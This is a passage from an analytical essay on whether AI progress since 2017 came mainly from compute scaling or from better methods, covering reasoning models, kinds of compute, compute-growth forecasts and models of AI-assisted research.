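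This could also explain why progress looks so steady in regressions on release dates. If developers stopped inventing anything and kept training the same kind of transformer on growing compute budgets, their efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the researcher also names the older method used for comparison and the compute budget.

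The opposite reading is that compute growth would have improved performance far less without the new methods. In the worked example, an LSTM needs 10^23 FLOP to reach the loss that a transformer reaches with about 1.6 × 10^20. Budgets might also have grown less. Josephson cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that efficiency gains typically lead companies to spend more on training, not less.

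Compute may also affect which methods researchers discover. Josephson argues that companies with more compute are more likely to find compute-dependent methods, because they can test ideas at the scales where those methods become useful. Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who says that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs are truly at the frontier. The transformer partly supports Davidson's view, because its inventors showed its advantage with a few times 10^18 FLOP, far below the scale at which it later mattered most.

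Both readings fit the same curves, because removing either factor also removes the interaction between them. But they have different consequences for the claim that scaling alone was enough. That claim is about using the old method with the new amount of compute, so it can't count gains that extra compute produced only through a newer method. This is a strong objection to the claim for the period since 2017. It is much weaker for the period since 2023, because the old method then already included the transformer and a better balance of parameters and text.

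## Do reasoning models change the answer?

The recipes of 2023 did not include reasoning training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and other developers followed within months. These reasoning models scored much higher after a little extra training compute, but they also use far more compute each time they answer. It is therefore no longer obvious whether "compute" should refer to the amount used in training or the amount used to answer.

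### What the training formula misses

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model trained to predict text. Its developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and gets feedback on its solutions.

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates training compute from the amount of text a model reads. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, often in many attempts at the same problem, so the size of the problem set is a poor guide to the compute used. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to write and six more to learn from. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying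 eight operations by 37 billion active parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives nearly the same figure. A researcher who gave R1 the token count of its base model, as Mertens and colleagues do for fine-tuned models, would leave out all of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

Counting that compute wouldn't explain much of the gain, though. It adds about 20% to the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, or 0.08 orders of magnitude, which at the MIT slope predicts a gain of only 0.06 in log-odds. Yet R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while the original V3 scores 133.1. That 6.6-point gap is larger than the 6 points the best non-reasoning models gained in a typical year. It may understate the effect of reasoning training, because V3 had already learned from the output of an earlier reasoning model.

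Some developers used even less compute. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10^23 FLOP, under 1% of the compute used for its base model, and Microsoft's for Phi-4-reasoning took under 0.01%. Both models did well on benchmarks. But their developers had first fine-tuned them on reasoning that other models generated, so these small runs depended on compute that someone else had already used.

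The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer, which can vary for a single model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on. Its score changes with that setting, while its training compute stays the same.

### Four kinds of compute

People use the word "compute" for at least four quantities:

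- **Initial training compute** is what a developer spends on teaching a model to predict text. The standard formula approximates it, and the MIT compute coefficient mostly measures its effect.
- **Post-training compute** covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, it was typically about a hundredth of initial training compute.
- **Answering compute**, usually called inference compute, recurs with every question. It depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens it writes.
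- **Experiment compute** goes into test runs, failed runs and other research before the final training run.

Here is an invented example of a developer replacing one model with a better one. The units are arbitrary.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 100 | 40 | 2.5 times less |
| Post-training | 1 | 20 | 20 times more |
| Answering, per question | 1 | 8 | 8 times more |
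| Experiments | 400 | 1,200 | 3 times more |

Training compute fell from 101 units to 60, so a decomposition based on it would attribute a negative contribution to scaling and more than the whole gain to methods. For the same two models, a decomposition based on post-training or answering compute could attribute the whole gain to scaling, if performance rose steeply enough with that compute.

Whether it makes sense to imagine "more compute with the same methods" also depends on what the compute is for. A developer could test the old recipe with more initial training. Testing it with 20 times more reinforcement learning makes sense only if the recipe already had a reinforcement learning stage that could use the extra compute. For experiments, the idea is close to a contradiction, since developers run experiments in order to change their methods.

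### The ten models missing from the MIT study

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked data on the compute these models use when answering. They report in a footnote that adding the ten doesn't change the shares of variance but does make frontier progress less dependent on scale, although scaling is still the largest driver. They give no figures for this version of the analysis.

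Ten extra models among more than 800 can hardly affect the shares of variance. But the frontier comparison uses only two models, so it could change a lot if the later one is a reasoning model.

By a rough calculation, scaling would account for at most 37–58% of the gain from Llama 2 70B to o1 on MMLU-Pro, if o1 scored at least as high as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o, the likely base of o1, at between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and reasoning training probably added less than 20%. The total is 15 to 76 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and at the MIT slope that increase contributes 0.9 to 1.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues may have used a larger estimate of o1's compute, which would help explain why scaling still came first in their version.

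Leaving out reasoning models was reasonable given the missing data, but it changes the meaning of "frontier". OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the last model in the MIT comparison, in February 2025. Epoch AI rates it at 137.6 on the Capabilities Index, five points below the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The MIT result therefore describes the best non-reasoning models, which by then trailed the best reasoning models.

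### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that frontier progress needs more training compute. The next month, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

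According to Epoch AI, reasoning techniques let a developer cut initial training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, which uses round numbers, a model that took $200 million of initial training and $2 million of ordinary post-training could be matched by one that took $20 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training with reasoning techniques.

The tenfold figure is a compute factor from Epoch AI's earlier analysis of reasoning models. Epoch AI used an S-curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models to estimate how much initial training compute a reasoning model's score would normally require, then divided that by the compute of the non-reasoning model it probably came from. For o1 relative to GPT-4o, the factor is about 9 on GPQA Diamond, the science test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central value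 of about 10.

At the MIT slope, a factor of 10 corresponds to a gain of 0.79 in log-odds, slightly more than the shared progress Mertens and colleagues found over their whole period. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is loose, but this is a very large gain for one innovation.

The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI had few models to work with and had to guess which base model some reasoning models came from. The GPT models on the curve also benefited from better methods as they grew, so the curve probably overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or guessing where someone took a photograph.

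Only part of the gain comes from training. For the Claude models, Epoch AI could compare scores with extended thinking on and off, and it found that training and longer answers contributed about equally. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of about 3.

OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5 partly because a smaller model was faster to develop, so GPT-5 doesn't show that more initial training had stopped working. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more time, experiments and high-quality training problems than it had. OpenAI was also under pressure to release quickly, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023.

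### Two and a half years on the Capabilities Index

The same pattern appears over a longer period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 an index score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150.0, though values differ by a fraction of a point between editions of the index. Most of the leading models released between the two, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

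Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gain of 24 points means little until it is converted to compute. The capability ratings in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow that conversion because they place GPT-4.5 at almost the same fraction of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as the index does. The slope of those ratings against compute shows how much compute would have had to grow to produce each gain by itself.

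| Models | Gain on the index | Compute growth needed | Estimated compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 11.4 points | 18-fold | 6-fold to 27-fold |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 12.8 points | 28-fold | probably a decrease |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24.2 points | about 500-fold | probably below 27-fold |

A threefold increase in compute would explain only about 18% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. To explain all of it, the slope would have to be nearly six times as steep. The slope could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a factor of six is hard to believe. GPT-4's rating is also uncertain, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Even at the top of that interval, the gain would be 17 points, and explaining it by compute alone would take about a 90-fold increase.

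The speed of progress also fits this account. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. By the same conversion, increasing compute fivefold each year adds about 6 points a year. Scaling alone would therefore have roughly produced the older trend if the best models had kept up with the most compute-intensive ones, though most did not. To produce the newer trend through scaling alone, compute would have to grow almost 40-fold a year.

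Reasoning training may not account for all of the acceleration. Epoch AI dates the break in the trend to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, and says only that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

### Compute growth in a different place

Defenders of scaling can reply that developers kept scaling compute and only changed which kind. There is decent evidence for this. OpenAI has said that o3, announced as finished four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, which Epoch AI interprets as compute for reasoning training. An OpenAI chart shows scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, rising fairly steadily with the logarithm of that compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's reasoning compute and scored around 25%. This pattern looks a lot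 like an ordinary scaling law, but for a stage of training that the standard compute figure barely reflects.

Even a large increase in post-training compute can have little effect on total training compute if post-training starts as a small share of it. Suppose initial training takes 100 units and post-training takes 1, for a total of 101. Increasing post-training tenfold raises the total to 110. Increasing it 100-fold raises the total to 200, about double the original.

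This reply rebuts the claim that compute no longer matters, but it gives less support to the claim that compute alone was enough. A developer in 2023 could have reached GPT-5's scores by putting a hundred times more compute into the post-training techniques of the time only if those techniques also improved with scale, and nobody has shown that they would have. The gain seems to have needed both the new technique and the compute, so it is largely due to their interaction. Epoch AI also acknowledges that innovations in data or algorithms, rather than compute, may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models so far.

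Researchers also disagree about how well reinforcement learning scales. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that a developer typically needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more compute to answer. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore brings about half the gain of a tenfold increase in answering compute. Ord concludes that developers could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning only because they started with so little, and that most further gains from reasoning will require models to write more tokens per answer. If Ord is right, much of the recent progress depends on answering compute, which training compute figures don't include.

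Rapid growth in post-training compute could not continue for long. If it starts at 1% of the compute used for initial training and grows tenfold every four months, it matches initial training in eight months. After that, a developer can scale it only as fast as total training compute grows. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the rise in training compute between GPT models, and "GPT-6" to use more than GPT-4.5. But it warned that developers might run short of good text or of suitable problems for reinforcement learning.

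### How OpenAI spent its compute

Final training runs are only a small part of what a developer spends on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on running models for users. The $5 billion combines $3 billion that press reports labeled as training compute with about $2 billion for research. The $2 billion is partly a guess, because the reports gave the cost as $1 billion a year spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. The reports relied on investor documents that projected the last quarter.

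GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive final run. Multiplying Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and hourly price gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. The other models from that period, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the early reasoning models, were much cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, all the final runs together would have cost between $0.15 billion and $1.5 billion. The middle values add up to about $450 million, or around 9% of the $5 billion, and the high end is about 30%. The rest went mainly into experiments and unreleased models.

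This omission would not affect a decomposition if compute for experiments and final runs always grew in proportion, because only the ratio of new to old compute matters. In 2025 the two probably moved in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's total computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. About half went to research and training in 2025, compared with roughly three-quarters of spending in 2024, so capacity for research and training about tripled. Over the same period, OpenAI replaced GPT-4.5 with a model that took less compute to train.

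So OpenAI improved its models in 2025 while using less compute for final runs, but three times more research compute in total. That increase doesn't show that scaling alone would have produced the gains, because experiments improve a model only through the methods and data they produce. But it does mean that GPT-5 took a lot of compute to develop, and that a developer with a small research budget might not have been able to copy it.

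### The leading models of 2026

Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 seems to have been correct. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the company's statement that this was its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the company had never used that many for pre-training before. Pre-training is therefore growing again, at least at OpenAI.

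OpenAI has not said how many operations the run took. LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT 6* estimates that pre-training lasted from about January to July 2026. If 100,000 chips ran for 180 days at the speed and utilization assumed earlier for H100s, they would perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, which is 1.1 to 5 times the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5. The true figure could be well above this because OpenAI used Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips, or below it if the full cluster ran for only part of that time.

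Some of that compute may not have been aimed at benchmark scores. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that a great deal of Astra's compute goes into safety and alignment. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

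The compute a model uses to answer is just as hard to determine. Astra has several levels of reasoning effort, each with its own score and cost. At the highest level, it scores 53 on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), six points more than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It costs about 60% more per task than Sol at that level but writes fewer tokens. The higher price per token could reflect a bigger model that needs more compute for each token, or just a larger profit margin.

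There also seems to be no usable public compute figure for Anthropic's leading models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 on the Capabilities Index, 12.5 points above GPT-5. Compute would have had to grow roughly 25-fold in ten months to produce that gain by itself. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, it would have grown less than fourfold in that time. A bigger jump is possible because GPT-5 was an unusually small training run for its time, but without a compute estimate for either model, nobody outside the companies can check whether one happened.

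The MIT decomposition therefore cannot be rerun on today's frontier models. LifeArchitect.ai was its main source for closed models, but the site's GPT-6 page offers Astra's parameter and token counts only to institutional clients. Most of the public data covers whole companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but those totals combine training and experiments with the cost of serving users. They show that compute is still growing quickly, but not how much of it went into any one model.

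## What happens to frontier progress if compute growth slows?

A rough forecast of frontier progress doesn't require a compute figure for any one model. It requires only the effect of compute on scores, the rate at which compute grows and the rate at which methods improve. If developer and model effects average out over time, the regression equation becomes

yearly gain in log-odds = β × log10(yearly compute growth) + yearly shared progress

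With the MIT coefficient of 0.79, fivefold compute growth adds 0.79 × 0.70 = 0.55 a year. Shared progress of 0.69 between periods about 1.6 years apart comes to 0.43 a year. At that rate of compute growth, the two contributions are similar in size. The table is only arithmetic on coefficients from Mertens and colleagues, who don't make this forecast. Its last column shows how long a frontier score would take to rise from 50% to 90%.

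| Yearly compute growth | From compute | From shared progress | Total gain in log-odds | Years from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 2.2 |
| 2.2-fold (half as many orders of magnitude) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 3.1 |
| None | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 5.1 |

Halving compute growth would make the yearly gain 28% smaller, and stopping it would make the gain 56% smaller.

Both inputs are uncertain. Across the 95% interval for β, the contribution of fivefold growth ranges from 0.29 to 0.82. The 0.43 is an average over progress that, according to the regression, all came before mid-2024, and it leaves out reasoning training, a large omission. If reasoning techniques are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, they would make up for about 17 months of fivefold annual growth.

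Mertens and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They think it is uncertain whether compute can keep growing at its historical rate, and that if it can't, frontier progress may slow significantly because it will have to rely more on better methods. This assumes that methods won't improve faster to compensate, and it reflects their estimate that frontier compute grew about 200-fold a year. At that rate, compute growth would supply about 81% of the yearly gain, so losing it would slow progress far more than the table suggests.

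### If better methods need experiments

In the table, shared progress stays at 0.43 a year even when compute stops growing. That may be too optimistic, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute. Experiments and unreleased models used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

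Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built this dependence into *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. As before, a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in human working time. Let C be training compute, E experiment compute and A the multiplier from better methods. With the exponents renamed, the model is

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1 − q) × E^p

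F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent p measures how much extra experiments help, and q measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing the second line by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^p / A^q. If experiment compute grows steadily, that ratio settles down, which means that A^q must grow as fast as E^p. In logarithms,

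growth in A = (p / q) × growth in E

If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, then

growth in time horizon = slope × (1 + p / q) × growth in compute

The slope is how much the time horizon responds to effective compute. Progress is now proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves progress. Applied to the MIT coefficients, this would lower the yearly gain to 0.49 instead of 0.71, and the rise from 50% to 90% would take about 4.5 years instead of 3.1. If compute stopped growing, progress would fade gradually, because a fixed stock of chips can still run new experiments every year.

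To put numbers in the model, the team estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Converting dollars into FLOP required guesses about chips, prices and utilization. Over those years, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. For future growth, the team used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported in the press in 2025. These imply that compute will keep growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slow.

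The model predicts that AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For systems that must succeed 80% of the time, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Because methods barely vary within a family, the model predicts a straight line between the logarithms of compute and time horizon, with the same slope in both families. A single slope fitted 30 data points well (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how each developer divided compute between parameters and text). The trend leveled off slightly for the larger models. When the team allowed for that curvature, the delay to a one-week horizon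 grew from two years to seven.

This test supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't show whether progress in methods depends on experiment compute, the assumption that makes the predicted delays so long. Strict proportionality between progress and compute growth also fits recent history poorly, since the pace of frontier progress roughly doubled after April 2024 and the pace of compute growth did not. The forecast's dates may therefore be too late, even if a compute slowdown would still delay progress.

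Developers could also soften a slowdown by moving compute between uses. A company that spends 10% of its research compute on final training runs could raise that share to 50%, giving it five times the training compute without new chips. By the MIT coefficient, that would add 0.55 in log-odds, as much as a year of ordinary compute growth. But the company could do this only once, and its experiments would lose 44% of their compute.

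### How much compute past innovations needed

Another way to judge the role of experiments is to examine the history of individual methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

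If we exclude innovations that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware's speed grew 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of this growth.

Even so, many important methods took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the innovations used negligible FLOP. Many of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Researchers can check such methods without training a whole model, although they may need many chips to test them at scale.

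Barnett then asked which of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a strict compute limit. About half used no more compute than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he doesn't estimate a delay in years.

Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, though, because a few methods matter far more than the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identifies two big advances, the transformer and Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text. The transformer would have fit easily within these limits, but Chinchilla would not, because training that model alone took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 15,000 times as much as all the transformer experiments.

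The catalog also understates the compute behind each success. It omits failed experiments and later work showing that a method still worked at larger scale, and it doesn't cover closed models or post-training. But researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and abandoned weak ideas sooner. Barnett expects compute limits to matter more over time. If the trends continue, the median innovation that involves substantial experiments will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, more than it took to train Llama 2 70B.

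If experiments need to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep producing new methods, and compute growth slows from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, compute would fall only slightly short of what they need. But it isn't clear that experiments need to grow at all. Researchers may have run larger ones simply because they had the chips.

### Replacing chips with researchers

Research also depends on people, and companies could hire more of them if chips became scarce. In an appendix, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds human researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff growth makes little difference because it is much slower than compute growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites staff growth of up to threefold a year at frontier companies. Even at that rate, the same equation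 gives a slowdown of about 38% if compute was growing fivefold a year before its growth halved.

AI systems that do research could expand the research workforce much faster. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed progress up again.

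Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors examine this possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or training compute. Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better methods. The loop sustains an acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of methods on capability > 1

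They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, because a model gains 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of ln(compute), and they assume that better methods have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

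The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score makes engineers about 9% more productive. Engineers surveyed for Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview said that AI made them about four times as productive. The estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4^(1/16) is 1.09), because there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return below 9%.

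The threshold may also be too low. The estimate of 6.5 points per unit of ln(compute) comes from comparing different models, and the larger ones also tended to have better methods. Within Meta's model families, the slopes are only about 4 points when converted to the same index, which would raise the threshold to roughly 25%. At either threshold, AI labor does not yet seem able to sustain faster progress without growth in other inputs, though it could make a slowdown milder.

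But the return is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. According to METR's (2026) note on the paper, two of its authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration very loose, find the evidence for bottlenecks less than overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

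Much depends on how easily research labor can replace experiments. If the two are close substitutes, a larger AI workforce could compensate for scarce chips by designing better experiments or working out answers by reasoning. But if each idea needs a large test, the extra workers would mostly wait for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an earlier attempt to measure this substitutability from changes in relative prices as inconclusive. It suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

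Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips, so when the total supply is fixed, each additional one leaves less compute for experiments and training.

Better methods might also stop helping if training runs don't grow. As an extreme case, the paper's appendix considers

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further achieves nothing, however many researchers are working on it. Real progress is unlikely to have such a hard ceiling, but methods whose benefits grow with scale would push it in that direction.

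### Is compute growth slowing?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the ten most compute-intensive models at any given time has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It attributes this growth to three sources.

| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share of growth in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

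The shares come from the median growth rates of the three factors. Those rates multiply to only 3.6-fold because many models lack data on at least one factor. Better use of each chip's capacity may also have contributed a little, but Epoch AI had too few observations to include it.

Training time is the source of compute growth most likely to run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions, and estimates that runs have been lengthening about 1.4-fold a year. At that pace, a run as long as GPT-4.5's (an estimated 90 to 165 days) would reach a full year in 2.4 to 4.2 years, between late 2026 and 2028. If a third of compute growth then disappeared and nothing replaced it, growth would fall from fivefold to 2.9-fold a year. By the MIT coefficients, the yearly gain would drop from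 0.98 to 0.80.

Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, and so far they have been adding them quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Developers can also spread one training run across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

Growth in the world's supply of AI chips has slowed. The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

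The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of that year. If they start at 20% and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's supply.

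To keep compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year, from a level that could already be about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) draws that conclusion from Anthropic's expansion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the largest buyers have less room to fund more spending from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta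 and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. User demand also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, which gives companies a reason to move chips away from research.

These trends suggest how large a slowdown might be, but there is too little data on closed models since early 2025 to tell whether the largest training runs have started to grow more slowly. If the leading companies' compute growth fell from fourfold a year to between 2.5-fold and 3-fold, the MIT coefficients imply that the yearly gain would shrink by 11–18% if methods kept improving at the same pace. If methods slowed in proportion to compute, the gain would shrink by 21–34%.
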